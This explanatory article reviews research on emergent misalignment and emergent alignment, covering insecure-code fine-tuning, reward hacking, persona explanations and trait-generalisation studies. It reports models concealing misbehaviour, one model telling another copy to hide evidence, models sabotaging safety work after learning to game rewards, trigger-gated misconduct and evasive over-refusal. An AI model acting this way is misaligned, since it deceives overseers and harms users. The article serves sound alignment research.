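GPT-5.6 Sol also concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR of its attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. Experiments on fine-tuning suggest that learning one bad habit can lead a model to develop others, though cheating and concealment might be separate habits that each happened to earn reward.

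### From insecure code to bad advice

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and unsafe answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

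Their controls help explain the broad misconduct. Training on secure code did not cause it, and it largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the two sets of insecure-code examples are nearly identical except for the intent they imply. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. According to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), its wider misconduct also appeared only with the trigger, so a test without the trigger would have missed it.

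The theorem about omitted attributes doesn't explain this result, because recommending crime in answer to unrelated questions doesn't make a model better at writing insecure code.

Emergent misalignment can also arise from training data other than code, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. In OpenAI's example, GPT-4o was asked for ten quick ways to make money. The ordinary model began with freelance work and selling valuables. After the model was fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

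Traits can spread from a very small training set. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on answers to as few as 36 items from personality questionnaires. No item contained an instruction to deceive or harm anyone, but the models behaved differently on unrelated tasks after training. Their answers also changed on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training set.

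### When gaming itself is the lesson

These studies trained models to imitate bad examples, while two others tested what happens when a model learns specification gaming. Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of gaming harmless tasks, such as writing poetry or simple code. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* reports that these models then fantasised about establishing dictatorships and encouraged harmful actions.

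At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to the way developers train real systems. They first trained models on factual information about ways to game a reward, then used RL on coding tasks that the models could game. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the models reliably learned to exploit the reward. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work, though the training didn't reward sabotage.

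The timing alone doesn't prove that learning to game caused the other traits, since the model could have changed in other ways at the same time. Inoculation prompting, which instructs a model to misbehave during training, is more informative. Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained this way misbehaves less once the instruction is removed. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a similar method to reduce the spread of other traits from gaming. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* reports a possible explanation, that bad behaviour is less surprising when the prompt asks for it, so training changes the model less broadly.

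As in the security-course control, the model's wider conduct depended on what the behaviour implied as well as on the behaviour itself.

### Unpopular taste

Fine-tuning a model on even harmless opinions can make it misaligned. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff noticed that misaligned models tended to express unpopular taste in art, music and atmosphere. To test whether training on unpopular taste would cause misalignment, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular preferences in response to open questions about taste. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time, on average, to the questions from the original study of emergent misalignment.

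A control model trained on popular preferences, expressed just as strongly, gave notably fewer misaligned answers. Training on unpopular preferences still had an effect when the answers were mild and included longer explanations. Woodruff also found the pattern in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

This result links bad taste with misconduct but doesn't show that one causes the other. One reader of the post suggested that the model might have learned to say unpopular things, since crime and bigotry are unpopular too. Another pointed out that the test questions include requests for advice, where a harmful answer is harmful whether or not it is unpopular. A third suggested that the training answers sound deliberately provocative, and proposed repeating the experiment with the same tastes expressed sheepishly. If the misconduct disappeared, provocation would be a better explanation than taste.

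The 15.9% is also hard to compare with other studies' figures, because *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* finds that the rate depends strongly on the questions. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* proposes distinguishing levels of generalisation and excluding some results from the count. A model trained on bad medical advice has generalised much less if it gives bad advice about diet than if it recommends robbing a bank.

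### One principle for everything

If bad traits spread, good ones might too. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how much good conduct they could get from the single principle of doing what is best for humanity. A language model wrote two answers to each of 97,706 questions. A much larger model chose the better answer in each pair, guided by one of nine wordings of the principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

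The 175-billion-parameter preference model trained on the general principle recognised some problematic traits, such as a stated desire for power, nearly as well as a model trained on principles specifically against those traits. It also recognised ordinary harmful answers better than a model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, although its training hadn't targeted such answers. It did less well on statements about an AI's right to its own identity, preferring the safer answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models with up to 52 billion parameters generally failed to recognise the subtler traits when trained on the general principle.

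After RL with this reward alone, the language model became evasive, so Kundu and colleagues also trained a version with a reward for helpfulness. Human testers found that version about as helpful as a model trained with specific principles against harm, and nearly as harmless. It expressed much less desire for power or survival.

However, the model also declined to express a view on almost anything, including whether a country should welcome immigrants. Some of its apparent lack of ambition may therefore have been general reticence. The principle wasn't the only cause either, because the researchers had generated the training questions to probe problematic traits. Kundu and colleagues also warn that they removed only the stated desires, which may not make a system reliably safer.

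### Good conduct in one area

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, ran an experiment closer to the reverse of the insecure-code one. They started with a small Mistral model that had been trained only to be helpful and gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of the test requests. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed training requests that overlapped with another category reserved for testing. Even the worst of the resulting models gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

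A model could achieve this just by learning to refuse suspicious requests, so Del Pinal and colleagues also tested whether models adopted the ethical code behind their training answers. They had produced the safe answers under four codes, based on consequences, duty, virtue and obedience to humans, and they asked each model whether it agreed with statements typical of each code. Models trained on the consequentialist answers came to agree more with consequentialist statements and less with duty-based ones, and those trained on the duty-based answers did the opposite. This suggests that the models had learned more than refusal. The evidence for the other two codes is weaker, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics and the results for obedience were unclear.

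In the largest test, from OpenAI, Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary RL data with conversations that tested 15 desirable traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The reward for these conversations depended on whether the model showed the trait being tested. They compared this model with one that received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

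The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In another run, where all the added conversations were about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, which encourage cheating, its score for avoiding gaming rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

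In another, more relevant control, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the added conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas seven did when they rewarded the traits. Good conduct therefore spread from one subject to others, but it didn't arise from a reward for being useful. The experiment supports specifying good traits in some situations and hoping that they extend to the rest, but not leaving them out of the objective altogether.

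The trained model also refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals can't explain all the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. The researchers found no loss of ability, and the model's scores on graduate-level science and software engineering rose. But many of the alignment evaluations test forms of honesty that the training had rewarded under other names, so it is debatable how far the traits generalised beyond what the training rewarded.

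### Why traits might travel together

Most of these researchers favour some version of the same explanation. A language model learns from text by many different people which traits tend to occur together. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call one version the persona selection model. As Del Pinal and colleagues summarise it, a model learns to simulate many characters before it becomes an assistant, and later training brings out and refines one of them. Training on one behaviour therefore favours the kind of character who would behave that way, along with that character's other traits.

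A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could explain the security-course control. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 1% to a malicious character and 99% to a well-meaning one. When someone asks for ordinary code, the malicious character secretly writes a security hole half the time and the well-meaning one does so 1% of the time. One insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises its probability to about 34%. A second independent example raises it to about 96%. If the request is for a security course, both characters would supply the flawed code equally often, so the examples leave the probability at 1%. Gradient descent doesn't do this calculation, but it may have a similar effect.

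The same reasoning suggests that rewarding a model for correct answers should have little effect on its character if the reward has no loopholes. Kind and cruel people give the same answer to a sum, so a correct answer isn't evidence of kindness or cruelty. But dishonest people are more likely to pass a test by exploiting a bug, so rewarding a model for doing this could make its wider conduct worse.

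More direct evidence comes from inside the models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a few directions in a model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad training data have in common, and they are already present before fine-tuning. To remove a direction u (with length 1) from the activity h, one calculates

h′ = h − (h·u)u

For example, if h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced up to 45.4% misalignment. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects increased misalignment, as one would expect if varied wrongdoing is better evidence of a bad character than repeated mistakes about one subject, such as cars.

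The explanation may also work in the other direction. In December 2025, Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice suppressed internal features associated with explaining and giving advice, and that reactivating these features restored better conduct.

### Objections to the explanation

A rival account, given in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow fine-tuning merely erodes a model's earlier safety training. Earlier work reported in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* partly supports this, since fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken safety training to some degree. But erosion alone doesn't easily explain why training on the same insecure code did so much less damage when the code was for a course. Both processes could be at work, with erosion making a bad character easier to bring out.

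The links between traits may also be weaker than talk of a single character suggests. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but makes a model's rank on one evaluation a weak guide to its rank on another. A model could, for example, be honest but reckless. Noisy tests or training aimed at particular faults could hide a stronger link.

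A model that learns a character from human writing also picks up assumptions from that writing. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the model to decide what is good for humanity, and that its interpretation will depend on culture, language and period. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that this could favour perspectives common in the training data, in ways that are hard to detect before people use the system. The study of unpopular taste suggests that such associations can be odd.

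Many of these experiments deliberately train a model on a few narrow examples. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* cites a warning that such models may not be valid stand-ins for more general ones. A commercial model gets far more training on far more varied tasks, which could weaken its inherited characters or entrench one of them. Jagadeesh and colleagues found some evidence of entrenchment. When they fine-tuned their trait-trained model on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that hadn't yet gone through any RL. The difference may therefore have come from RL in general rather than from rewarding good traits.
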